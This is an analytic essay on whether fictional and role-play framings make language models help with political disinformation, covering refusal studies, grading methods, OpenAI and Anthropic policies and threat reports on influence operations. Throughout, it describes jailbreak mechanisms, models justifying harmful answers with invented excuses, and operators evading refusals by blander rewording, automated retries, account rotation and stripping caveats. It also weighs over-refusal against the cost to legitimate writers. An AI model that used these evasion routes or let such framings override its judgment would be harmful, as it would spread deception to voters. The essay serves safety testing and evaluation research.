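### When the model accepts the excuse

The relay results do not rule out that the model judges the request acceptable. It could recognize that the request concerns a harmful act and then treat the professional setting as sufficient reason to help. In that case too, the harm signal would still be present at the request and fade before the answer. Comparing each wrapper with an equally long one that offers no justification would help separate the two explanations.

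More direct evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models after additional training on mathematics or code. These models gave unsafe answers to plainly harmful requests 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the versions without this training. In many cases, the model justified answering with a reason the user hadn't given, such as that the user might be writing a story or testing a company's security.

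In one case that Yong and Bach traced sentence by sentence, the model's internal signal of harmfulness fell as these excuses accumulated, and its signal for compliance rose. Strengthening the harmfulness signal after an excuse could restore the refusal. A user who supplies a fictional purpose may be giving the model a similar excuse, but Yong and Bach did not test this.

A fictional framing is sometimes legitimate. A novelist may need a convincing liar, and safety training can make a model worse at writing one. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray villains less faithfully than good characters and have particular trouble with deceit and manipulation. A model that refused whenever it detected harm in a story would be less useful to such writers, so developers need policies on which fiction is acceptable.

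### Framings that do hide the harm

It remains plausible that some rewritten requests succeed because the model fails to recognize the harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A persona framing left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal. Rewriting the request's meaning suppressed the harm signal instead, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. Literary rewriting, which had large effects on refusal rates, may resemble the rewritten requests more than the persona framing, but *HARC* did not test it.

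An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found a weaker harm signal after successful jailbreaks in most of the models it tested. To confirm that it had found a harmfulness direction, the study showed that adding the direction caused refusals. Zhao and colleagues later showed that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusals, so the earlier test could not distinguish between them.

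Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, even when it had been missing from the prompt. They then trained models to activate the harm and refusal signals together, and average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level in both models. This supports the idea that a model can recognize harm without that recognition leading to refusal, although the training also included ordinary refusal examples, which probably contributed to the drop.

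### Would a test of harm recognition predict refusal?

A high score on harm recognition would poorly predict refusal under a new framing. The reasoning models in Yong and Bach's study labeled the harmful requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy and still answered most of them. Models can also keep recognizing harm after losing refusal behavior for reasons unrelated to framing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this for eight models after additional training on harmless data, so repeating a recognition test after such training could miss the loss of refusal.

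The gap between recognizing a harm and refusing to help with it also varies by subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models correctly identified a harm but still gave substantial guidance on causing it. The figure was 4% for trafficking, 14% for elections and 79% for surveillance. Recognition is therefore a much less reliable sign of refusal for surveillance than for trafficking.

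A low recognition score is more useful, because a model is unlikely to refuse a harm that it doesn't detect. The model's internal harm signal can also serve as a separate safeguard. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on one model, Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier.

The signal at the start of the answer is closer to the refusal, but a tester can measure it only after adding the framing, and by then it is simpler to let the model answer. Outside testers also usually can't see a commercial model's internal state. Testers therefore still have to try a new framing to find out whether the model refuses under it.

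The tests should also combine the parts of a framing. In the relay study, the persona, scenario and instructions raised harmful compliance by a total of about 22 points when each was added separately to a plain request. Adding all three together raised it by 66 points, to 80%. A developer who tested each part alone and added up the effects would have expected about 36%.

Finally, the grader needs to read past the opening of an answer. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an intervention made a model start with a refusal, but the persona in the prompt then shifted the answer back toward the harmful content. A grader that read only the first sentence would have counted that answer as safe.

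## When does an answer inside a fiction count as a failure?

Suppose a novelist is writing about Dell Marrow, a councilor in the invented town of Harrow Bay. Marrow stole money meant for the sea wall and is now running for mayor. The novelist asks a chatbot for Marrow's election leaflet, and the chatbot writes: "Dell Marrow has kept Harrow Bay dry for twelve years. Ask his opponent where the sea wall money went."

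The leaflet in the story is dishonest because the plot requires it. If the model refuses plain requests for dishonest leaflets, a grader that fails every such leaflet would find that fiction makes the model much less safe. From the same answers, a grader that fails only leaflets someone could use in a real election might find no effect.

### When the leaflet would work outside the novel

One way to judge the leaflet is to consider what someone could do with it outside the conversation. It counts as a failure if it is ready or nearly ready to use and using it would deceive or harm people. The second condition is needed because an honest leaflet for a real candidate is also ready to use, and that is ordinary campaigning.

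| Version of the leaflet | Use outside the novel | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Invented town, candidate and opponent | None until someone replaces the names and local details | Legitimate fiction |
| A scene in which Marrow's daughter reads two lines aloud and realizes he is lying | Almost none | Legitimate fiction |
| The opponent is a real mayor who took no money | A false accusation, ready to print | Failure |
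| The same accusation under the heading "From a novel" | The same, after deleting one line | Failure |
| The wrong polling day for a real election | Works on any voter who believes it | Failure |

Invented names make an accusation harmless because it no longer has a real target. They don't do the same for a wrong polling day, which can mislead voters whoever the candidates are. Claude therefore responded sensibly to the novelist in Anthropic's September tests when it wrote the scene about a deceptive phone call but left out the script.

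Labels offer little protection if a user can delete them, as with the named fallacies in DeflectBench, and invented names are easy to replace. But a user who swaps a real mayor into Marrow's leaflet has supplied the target and the lie, and the model has contributed only a sentence of familiar rhetoric. The model would have contributed much more if it had added convincing details about a real sea wall contract. A grader should therefore consider how much the model contributed as well as how many edits the user would still need to make.

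### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, tells the models to help with role-play and creative work without insisting on a balanced view. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes, most recently in August 2026, but none of them concerns political content or fiction for adults.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is writing a satirical news article and wants made-up government statistics. The model should supply them, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. That is a good reason not to call the answer a lie, but it applies only to the user. Someone who later sees a fake unemployment figure without the article may well believe it.

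OpenAI's rules on political persuasion depend mainly on the audience. The model may write a persuasive speech for a real candidate that addresses the general public, but it may not write content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups. Marrow's leaflet would pass because it addresses the whole town. OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid political campaigning, so users aren't allowed to campaign with a speech even if the model is allowed to write it.

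A version that played on pensioners' fears would probably count as a failure, even in a novel. OpenAI lists targeted manipulation under "restricted content", for which it allows no exceptions based on context. But it doesn't specify whether the pensioners of an invented town count as a demographic group, so careful graders could disagree.

The one exception for restricted content is text that the user supplies, which the model may translate, paraphrase or correct as long as it adds no new restricted material. So if the novelist pasted in the pensioner leaflet and asked for it in Spanish, the model should comply. OpenAI argues that the user already has the text and that many other tools could do the same job. This is convincing for a spelling check but less so for a translation, which lets the text reach people who couldn't have read the original. A test of editorial requests graded by these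 rules would pass some answers that an outside auditor would fail.

Anthropic's rules depend more on deception. They ban deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, and misleading information about voting. Marrow's leaflet is acceptable if it really is for a novel, which a grader usually can't check. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, also calls for treating political viewpoints with equal depth. A model that wrote corrupt candidates for only one party would violate this principle even if each answer looked fine by itself.

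The rules also change over time. Anthropic (2024) prohibited using Claude to promote any specific candidate, party or issue. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the company dropped its blanket limits because users found that the limits hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company kept the bans on deceptive uses and on targeting voters. An honest leaflet for a real candidate therefore broke the rules in 2024 but can comply with them now.

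Asking the user a question can count for or against a model. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives a question about what a requested item was for as an example of the model raising concerns earlier. If a model asked the novelist what the leaflet was for, graders following the two companies' approaches could mark the reply differently.

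### Four ways to grade the same answers

The table shows how four grading methods would probably treat four answers to the novelist.

| Answer | Search for refusal phrases | Three-way label | Usefulness for harm | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refused | Refusal | None | Safe |
| "I can't help mislead voters, but for your story...", then a leaflet with the wrong day for a real election | Refused | Harmful compliance | High | Unsafe |
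| The leaflet about Marrow | Answered | Other, or harmful compliance under a strict rubric | Low | Safe |
| An outline of how corrupt candidates shift blame, with no leaflet | Answered | Other | Low | Safe |

Searching for refusal phrases is easy and repeatable, but here it would flag two harmless answers as failures and miss the only dangerous one. OpenAI's rules include a similar case, in which a user who wants to build a bomb asks for the volume of a sphere, and the model declines to help with bombs but then gives the volume. OpenAI counts this as a violation, while a phrase search would probably count it as a refusal. Fiction adds another problem, because a character may say "I can't help you" while the narrator supplies everything the user wanted.

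The three-way label separates refusals, harmful compliance and everything else, such as harmless or incoherent answers. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, models refused prompts that combined a persona with a scenario about as often as prompts that combined a scenario with task instructions, but they supplied harmful content about 15 percentage points more often with the instructions. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this difference, because about a quarter of the answers to the persona and scenario were neither refusals nor harmful compliance.

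Counting refusals also exaggerated the effect of the scenario alone, which reduced refusals by 14 points but raised harmful compliance by only 5.4 points. The three-way label can still understate harm if graders mark partial help as "other", because the failure rate doesn't include that category.

Graders can account for partial help by scoring how useful an answer would be for causing harm. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scored answers by whether they could meaningfully facilitate the harmful request. It is hard to choose a baseline for usefulness. Marrow's leaflet would help a dishonest campaign as any competent attack line would, but a campaign volunteer could write it in a minute. A grader that ignores how easily people could write the answer themselves will overstate failure. Averaging can also hide serious failures. If usefulness runs from 0 to 1, ten trivial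 answers scored 0.1 each have the same average as one ready-made deception scored 1 and nine refusals scored 0.

OpenAI also tested the models against an attacker with a fixed number of attempts. A model passed only if it avoided unsafe help every time. This is a sensible way to measure resistance to a persistent user, but it magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe and its errors are independent, a model that gives 50 safe answers has about a 40% chance of failing the test.

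For its challenging prompts, OpenAI reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with its safety policies. Both a refusal and a partial answer that leaves out the forbidden part can pass. This suits fiction, because a model can pass by writing the scene without the dangerous text. But several permitted parts may add up to something harmful, and a grader that judges one conversation at a time won't detect the combination. The rate also depends on the policies, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores with those in earlier cards, partly because its policies and graders change.

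A broader measure is compliance with all of a company's behavioral rules, which OpenAI reports as 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test includes personality and tone, so the remaining 13% for GPT-5.4 is not a rate of harmful answers. A good average can also hide a weak area. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against developers' published rules, GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. For the main scores, each company's model was graded by a judge from the same company. If both applied a rule wrongly in the same way, the score would still be high.

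### What happens when graders and people disagree

Even a good rubric needs a check against human judgment. If m is the share of unsafe answers that a grader misses, f is the share of safe answers that it flags, and t is the true failure rate, then

measured failure rate = f + (1 − m − f) × t

If the errors are equally common in every framing, the measured difference between two framings is the true difference multiplied by (1 − m − f). If a grader had the error rates from the human check of Maple and colleagues' benchmark (m = 16.4% and f = 37.9%), the multiplier would be about 0.46, and a true rise of 20 points would be measured as a rise of about 9.

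Grading errors that vary with the framing are worse, because they can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% on both plain and fictional requests. The grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to plain requests and 20% of safe stories, perhaps because it treats a character's lie as a lie by the model. The measured rates would be 14.5% and 28%, and the tester would report that fiction nearly doubled the failure rate.

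Human checks therefore need to cover each framing separately. Leite and colleagues' human check of false news articles gave an overall rate close to the automatic one, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. Kanke's test had only agreement between two model graders, which is even weaker evidence because both may make the same mistakes.

### Why tests need legitimate dark fiction

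A model that refused every story about a corrupt candidate would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests, but it would be useless for political thrillers, satire and much teaching. Genuine writers probably far outnumber people who use fiction as a disguise, so small differences in how a model treats those writers matter a lot.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people ask for dark political fiction and 100 of them plan to misuse it. A model that refuses everyone stops those 100 and turns away 99,900 writers. A model that refuses 80% of the disguised requests and 2% of the genuine ones stops 80 and turns away about 2,000. Refusing everyone therefore stops 20 more people, some of whom could get the text elsewhere, and turns away nearly 98,000 more writers, or about 4,900 for each additional person stopped. That is hard to justify for campaign leaflets, though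 the balance would be different for weapons instructions, where one success could be catastrophic.

Anthropic's paired election prompts and OpenAI's tests both measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI checks for excessive or judgmental warnings as well as refusals. This matters because a model may write the political leaflet a novelist asks for, but lecture them about honest politics first.

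The legitimate requests in a test also have to be difficult enough. A model could handle Anthropic's requests for ordinary campaign material perfectly and still refuse to write Dell Marrow. A better match for a disguised request is a real novelist's request with the same crime, tone and format. These pairs also need checking, because one of the supposedly harmless requests in the relay study turned out to be harmful, and the test would have wrongly counted a refusal as a mistake.

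Needless refusals can affect more than one chatbot. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, warns that when an underlying model refuses political criticism, every application built on it may suppress the same speech, and that such biases are hard to detect. A satirist using one of these applications may never learn why it won't mock a particular government.

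### The case for ignoring the story

Some would say that usable text is harmful whatever surrounds it, because people who read a leaflet never see the conversation that produced it, and anyone can claim to be a novelist. OpenAI applies similar reasoning when a user gives his age and family situation and asks the model to change his vote. The model should offer general arguments rather than tailored ones, because otherwise people could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI also treats a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group as a failure even if the model adds a disclaimer.

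But OpenAI doesn't apply this reasoning everywhere. It wants its models to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it, although a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI admits that this is not ideal and considers any resulting abuse misuse by the user rather than a fault in the model. Treating the two cases differently is reasonable if the general shoplifting methods are widely known and the model leaves out detailed instructions, whereas a finished pamphlet can be used to persuade people immediately.

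Judging the text alone works well for most versions of the leaflet. A version that gives the wrong polling day or falsely accuses a real mayor counts as a failure, while Marrow's leaflet passes because it accuses no real person. This stricter view therefore allows more fiction than it first appears to.

Satire is harder to judge because it often needs real names and false statements. A fair standard would be whether readers could recognize the joke from the text alone, since people will share it without the original article. An absurd boast attributed to a real president would pass, while a plausible fake statistic would need its source or a change that made the joke obvious.

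Researchers who build disinformation detectors pose the hardest problem because they may need realistic examples, which can also be used as disinformation. A user's claim to be a researcher is no more reliable than a claim to be a novelist. Giving vetted researchers separate access, as Anthropic does in biology and cybersecurity, would let them work without making the same text available to anyone who claims to be a researcher.

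## What do people running real influence operations ask for?

In the influence operations that AI companies have exposed, people mostly used chatbots for routine newsroom or marketing work. They asked for rewritten articles, translations, campaign plans, software and polished reports for their superiors. Some requests were openly deceptive, but hardly any seem to have been framed as fiction.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It includes nine influence operations among the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not Fable or Mythos, so the cases provide no evidence about the model in the September system card.

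### Four operations that used Claude

One operator used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to clients. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the operator built dashboards for running about a thousand fake accounts on X. The software made each account look genuine for a while before using it, and let the user choose how many artificial views a politician got. One request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. Claude also helped build a system that used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 constituencies on race, religion and royalty.

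The Malaysian platform included an invented news site, for which Claude rewrote real local reporting. The site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the attribution removed. The operator also wanted intelligence dossiers with made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. The requests ranged from programming and copy-editing, which a model would do for almost anyone, to defamation. The company presented the platform to outsiders as a tool against disinformation, but Anthropic does not say whether the operator told Claude the same.

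The second operation was a network of about 70 invented news sites, which Anthropic traced to an advertising agency in France. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The prompts read like specifications for a publishing system, with a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages in each article. In some prompts, the operators asked for original articles. In others, they supplied a real journalist's article and asked for a version slanted toward a particular country and political leaning. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case.

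The agency seems to have taken whichever side its clients paid for. It sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences, and it signed the articles with the names of invented journalists.

In Bangladesh, a single person wrote a program that repeatedly asked Claude for a batch of 15 headlines, three detailed false news stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The stories favored the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator planned to turn the stories into livestreams for rural supporters with limited literacy.

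The program's file name contained the words "fake news", and the operator wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic reports no refusals here either, but it doesn't reproduce the prompts, so it is unclear how openly they described the stories as false.

The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Automation also makes refusals easy to overcome by retrying. If Claude had refused nine out of ten calls at random, about 1,000 calls would still have produced the same 100 batches. A refusal rate that would stop a person typing by hand may therefore only slow down a program, although refusals of near-identical prompts are not really random, and more calls give a developer more chances to notice the account.

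The fourth operation supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic with daily content. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, gave Claude the topics and told it to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to avoid formatting that would make the text look machine-written. Anthropic does not describe any story or invented justification around these requests.

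Much of the radio operator's other work was managing staff. Claude wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to keep. A tester looking for disinformation would probably not think to write a prompt about an employment contract, even though the contract helped the operator control the propaganda.

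### What operators did when Claude refused

Anthropic reports refusals in the Malaysian and Central African cases. Claude identified one of the Malaysian dossiers as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building toward the same capability.

In the Central African Republic operation, Claude flagged the political weighting in the system for scoring staff. The operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. Claude also refused the most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator switched to claims attributed to anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether these claims still named the same people. If they didn't, the refusal may have protected someone even though the propaganda continued.

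The Malaysian operator was refused several times but still made progress on the platform. A test of single prompts would miss that progress and count each refusal as a success. The operator's progress fits the results of SciIntBench, in which models refused covert requests for scientific misconduct far less often than open ones. Replacing an incriminating label with a neutral one makes a request more covert without changing what the user gets.

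Testers could imitate this by having a simulated user remove the offending word after each refusal and ask again, then grading everything the user has collected by the end. Anthropic's simulated users already reframe some requests, but the two cases suggest having them make the request blander, as the operators did, rather than invent an elaborate excuse.

Operators can also override a warning. In another of the nine cases, people producing material for Russian state media used Claude to edit it. Claude marked some claims as unverified, and one operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A grader who saw only Claude's first answer might have given it credit for the warning.

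A refusal may also send the operator elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

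OpenAI found posts online that matched the report, including its hashtag, but almost nobody had engaged with them. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own computers. ChatGPT can refuse to help with the plan, but its refusal can't prevent a campaign by someone with other models and hundreds of staff.

Editing the status report is an example of an ordinary editorial task. The report was meant for officials who already knew about the campaign, so editing it deceived nobody, even though it helped a deceptive operation run smoothly. The report also gave OpenAI much of its evidence, so OpenAI might have learned less about the operation if ChatGPT had refused every request from this user.

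### When a single request gives little away

The French network is the clearest case of deception that shows only across many requests. A publisher might reasonably ask a model to rewrite a story for conservative readers in a fixed format. The deception lay in the false bylines, the hidden owner and the opposite version of the same story on another site. The network's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a sign of coordination that Anthropic noticed but that no single prompt would have contained.

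Such a request could appear in either the harmful or the legitimate half of Anthropic's set of 600 election prompts. Refusing it would count as correct if it were in the harmful half and as a mistake otherwise. Readers can't tell from the text of the request which is right.

The same ambiguity appears in a Kenyan operation. Its operator supplied topics, talking points and hashtags and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 posts praising a government minister or attacking the opposition. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. A model that refused the template would have refused marketing as well as propaganda, although the instruction to make the posts look spontaneous is suspicious in both cases.

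But the deception was not always so well hidden. The instruction to insert pro-Russian talking points was explicit, and so was the Kenyan operator's request for posts that did not look like a campaign. Even a single batch of three news stories is deceptive if the prompt makes clear that they are invented. So undetectable deception can't fully explain why the models helped.

A test of openly harmful prompts therefore covers part of what operators ask for, but misses the rewriting, software and paperwork that make up much of the documented work. Anthropic's September set of simulated influence operations comes closer, because some of its users ask for editing and debugging while revealing their purpose in stages. Real operators may never reveal their purpose. They can also spread the work over many accounts, or keep their instructions in files that the model reads at the start of every session.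 Anthropic observed that operators increasingly rely on such files rather than individual prompts.

### How often role-play and fiction appear

Anthropic doesn't describe any influence operator presenting a request as fiction. Operators gave Claude a persona in two of the nine operations, but neither persona seems to have disguised the purpose.

One of these operations supported an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to talk to his contacts, so playing the role was itself the harm. In the other operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator called Claude "Deadshot" and gave it a standing file that made the purpose plainer by describing a mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. A persona may still have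 made Claude more willing to help, as personas combined with task instructions did in the relay study, but Anthropic doesn't compare Claude's responses with and without one.

The count also depends on what a tester calls role-play. Many operators asked for text in the voice of invented people, such as the Kenyan citizens in the batches of 50 posts. Role-play would be common if these requests counted, but the operators wanted the fake citizens' posts themselves. In most tests, testers use a character as a jailbreak, to get something the model would otherwise withhold.

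Some operators openly told the model who they were or what they were trying to do. Three Iranian operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on access from Iran, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which state institution they worked for and what their roles were. One user whom OpenAI banned asked for an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize and explained that the aim was to antagonize Donald Trump's team.

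Role-play and pretexts are easier to find in cybersecurity. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators posed as security testers doing defensive work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes state-linked hackers who told Google's Gemini to act as a security expert while they looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Google had also seen people pose as students or researchers to get restricted information.

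The difference probably arises because a request to break into a computer looks like an attack unless the user has permission. An attacker therefore has to explain why the request is legitimate, and can claim to be doing security testing. Someone who wants a slanted article or a batch of comments doesn't need a pretext, because journalists and marketers often ask for similar things. If this explanation is right, tests that use professional pretexts are more realistic for cybersecurity than for propaganda.

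Developers still have reason to test fictional framings of requests for political content. Influence operators may avoid stories because their plain and editorial requests already work. If a developer made its models much stricter about those requests, some operators would presumably try fiction next, and Galisai and colleagues' results suggest that many models would comply.

### What OpenAI and Google have seen

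OpenAI's reports from 2026 mostly fit the pattern in Anthropic's cases. The table compares six operations, with reach rated on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community or platform) to Category Six.

The information on the Russian-run research center in Latin America comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The tariff campaign appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the false institute in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

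| Operation | Main requests to ChatGPT | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Short articles, translations into Spanish, batches of comments | Low Category Four |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Long articles and social media posts | Low Category Four |
| Content for the Russian network Rybar and other accounts | Posts in several languages, batches of comments | High Category Three |
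| Chinese campaign about US tariffs and technology | Short comments, cartoons, work reports | Category One |
| False Russian-run institute claiming to be in Israel | Promotional posts, replies, logos, summaries | Low Category Three |
| False Russian-run research center in Latin America | Internal reports to a superior | Category Five |

None of these descriptions includes a fictional framing. In a campaign against US data centers, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. In the tariff campaign, according to OpenAI, it wrote large batches of comments that harassed other dissidents or repeated antisemitic tropes. The operators often asked for a specific number of short comments in a colloquial tone. The report doesn't compare the prompts, so it is unclear why ChatGPT refused the attacks on Li but wrote these comments.

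Models also give partial help in real use. The tariff operators asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by selected people and send alerts about them. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but offered no way to collect it for surveillance.

In the two operations with false institutions, ChatGPT produced only a small part of the material. The institute's website was largely stolen scholarship, with 34 of 36 sampled articles copied from elsewhere. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to advertise the site and told it to remove linguistic signs that they were Russian.

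The Latin American research center is stronger evidence against the idea that harmful output matters most. Bot Mutiny reports that most of the time OpenAI did not see the center's operators use ChatGPT to create campaign content, yet this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five. Local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for wrote much of the published research. Antoniuk reports that the operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, so some requests were closer to what a misuse test would contain. But even if the model had refused every request for a forged document, the operators could still have used it for the internal reports.

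Google Threat Intelligence Group saw influence operators use Gemini for research, writing, localization and help with code. It had not found the resulting content in circulation as of May 2026, and it judged that none of the attempts had given the campaigns a breakthrough capability. These findings are consistent with the other reports, although the content may have been published without the group finding it.

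### What players asked for in a disinformation game

Threat reports contain only what investigators choose to describe. In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which they could look at every request players made to a chatbot. They put 25 people into groups of five on a simulated online forum, where everyone had a chatbot. One player in each group secretly tried to shift the others' opinions on a controversial subject, such as euthanasia or foreign workers, and had to post at least one falsehood per round.

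The five secret disinformers most often asked the chatbot for strategic advice on how to play their role, which made up 27% of their requests. Another 20% were for background information and 18% for true facts or statistics, which players could use to support their case or twist into something false. So in about two-thirds of their requests, the disinformers did not ask the chatbot to write a falsehood.

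This supports the view that a test that only includes requests for false text misses much of what a deceiver wants. A chatbot also has almost no sensible grounds to refuse a request for a true statistic, because the user adds the lie afterward. When one player asked for "fake news", the chatbot's stories were so exaggerated that the player gave up and wrote the disinformation by hand.

The game can't show how people would word their requests to a commercial model. Lim and colleagues deliberately used a model without the usual safeguards, so players had no refusals to get around and no reason to invent a pretext. One player explained the game to the chatbot and asked for help staying hidden. The rules also rewarded avoiding suspicion, which may be why strategy came first. With only five disinformers, the percentages could easily differ in another group.

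### Which operations end up in the reports

The threat reports are better evidence of what operators do than of how often they do it. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. It doesn't say how many requests Claude refused in each operation, and nobody can count the operations it missed. Someone who asked for a fake leaflet, got a refusal and left would probably never appear in such a report.

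The selection of cases could hide fictional framings in particular, because an operator who tells Claude which propaganda office they work for is easier to catch than one who sustains a believable story about a novel. Companies may also leave out successful pretexts so that others don't copy them. But a company looking for new kinds of cases would have reason to include a clever use of fiction, so the absence of fictional framings from all nine is some evidence that they are not central to large operations. It is much weaker evidence about individuals who want a single false story.

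Few of the operations are known to have reached many real readers. Anthropic rated eight of them, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two and three in Category Three. Only the Central African operation reached Category Four, because it had a radio station. Anthropic did not rate the Russian state-media work, whose outlets already had audiences. Because Anthropic often sees material before publication, it also stopped some campaigns before they could grow.

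Who posted the text seems to have mattered more than its quality. In the Rybar case, OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single prompt. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The same compliant answer can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and a refusal test can't measure that difference.

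The most useful addition to the evidence on framing would be for a developer to label every request from the accounts it bans by framing, then publish how many of each kind the model refused, answered in part or answered in full. The sample would include only operators who got caught, and it would leave out most of the traffic needed for a forecast. But it would show whether the model often refuses these operations' plain requests, and how often a blander version of the same request succeeds.

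## Does the model under test behave like the product people use?

The model under test often behaves differently from the product. Developers usually test a model without some of the product's safeguards, and a model can sometimes distinguish a test from a real conversation. Either can make a refusal score too high or too low. The effect of safeguards is easier to study because a developer can switch them off and rerun the same prompts.

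### What surrounds the model

When someone types a request into a chatbot app, the model also receives the provider's standing instructions, placed ahead of the request. A classifier may check the request before the model answers, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring is slower and looks for patterns across many conversations. The company can then ban the user, but by that time the user already has the earlier answers.

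A developer interface lets a customer's program send text straight to the model. The customer writes the standing instructions or leaves them out, so any safety instructions in the provider's own app are missing. Other protections may remain, such as the content filter that caused most of the Claude refusals in Weidener and colleagues' test.

A tester therefore has to choose which combination to test. In its September card, Anthropic made this choice separately for each test, using Mythos 5.1 to show what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to show what the public gets. Fable's extra safeguards cover areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the choice probably matters little for tests about election lies.

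The claude.ai instructions matter more. On Anthropic's single harmful prompts, Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time without the instructions and 99.53% with them, which reduced failures by a factor of about eleven. Anthropic reports that the instructions also helped in conversations, though they made no clear difference in those about elections. Instructions at the top of a long conversation may lose influence as messages accumulate, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

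Anyone who uses the developer interface without these instructions gets the less careful version. Suppose one in ten harmful requests arrives that way, the requests are otherwise alike, and no other safeguard blocks them. That tenth would account for more than half of all failures, because 0.1 × 5.33% is larger than 0.9 × 0.47%. Determined users may well prefer the developer interface because it suits automation. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, wrote a program to request false news stories in batches.

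Figures on real misuse can have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of conversations. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations. The other figures in the analysis describe claude.ai, the consumer app. If the 0.002% figure does too, it excludes any operation that worked entirely through the developer interface.

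OpenAI also runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards. This is reasonable when looking for weaknesses in a model, since a good filter would hide them, but it can make the product look worse than it is. SecureBio's first result for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the biological classifiers off, would have been a far too pessimistic estimate for ChatGPT, because the versions with full safeguards refused every time.

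### When the product does worse than the test

Safeguards around a model don't guarantee that the product will beat the test score. For a filter that checks answers, the calculation is

chance that harmful text reaches the user = (chance that the model writes it) × (chance that the filter misses it)

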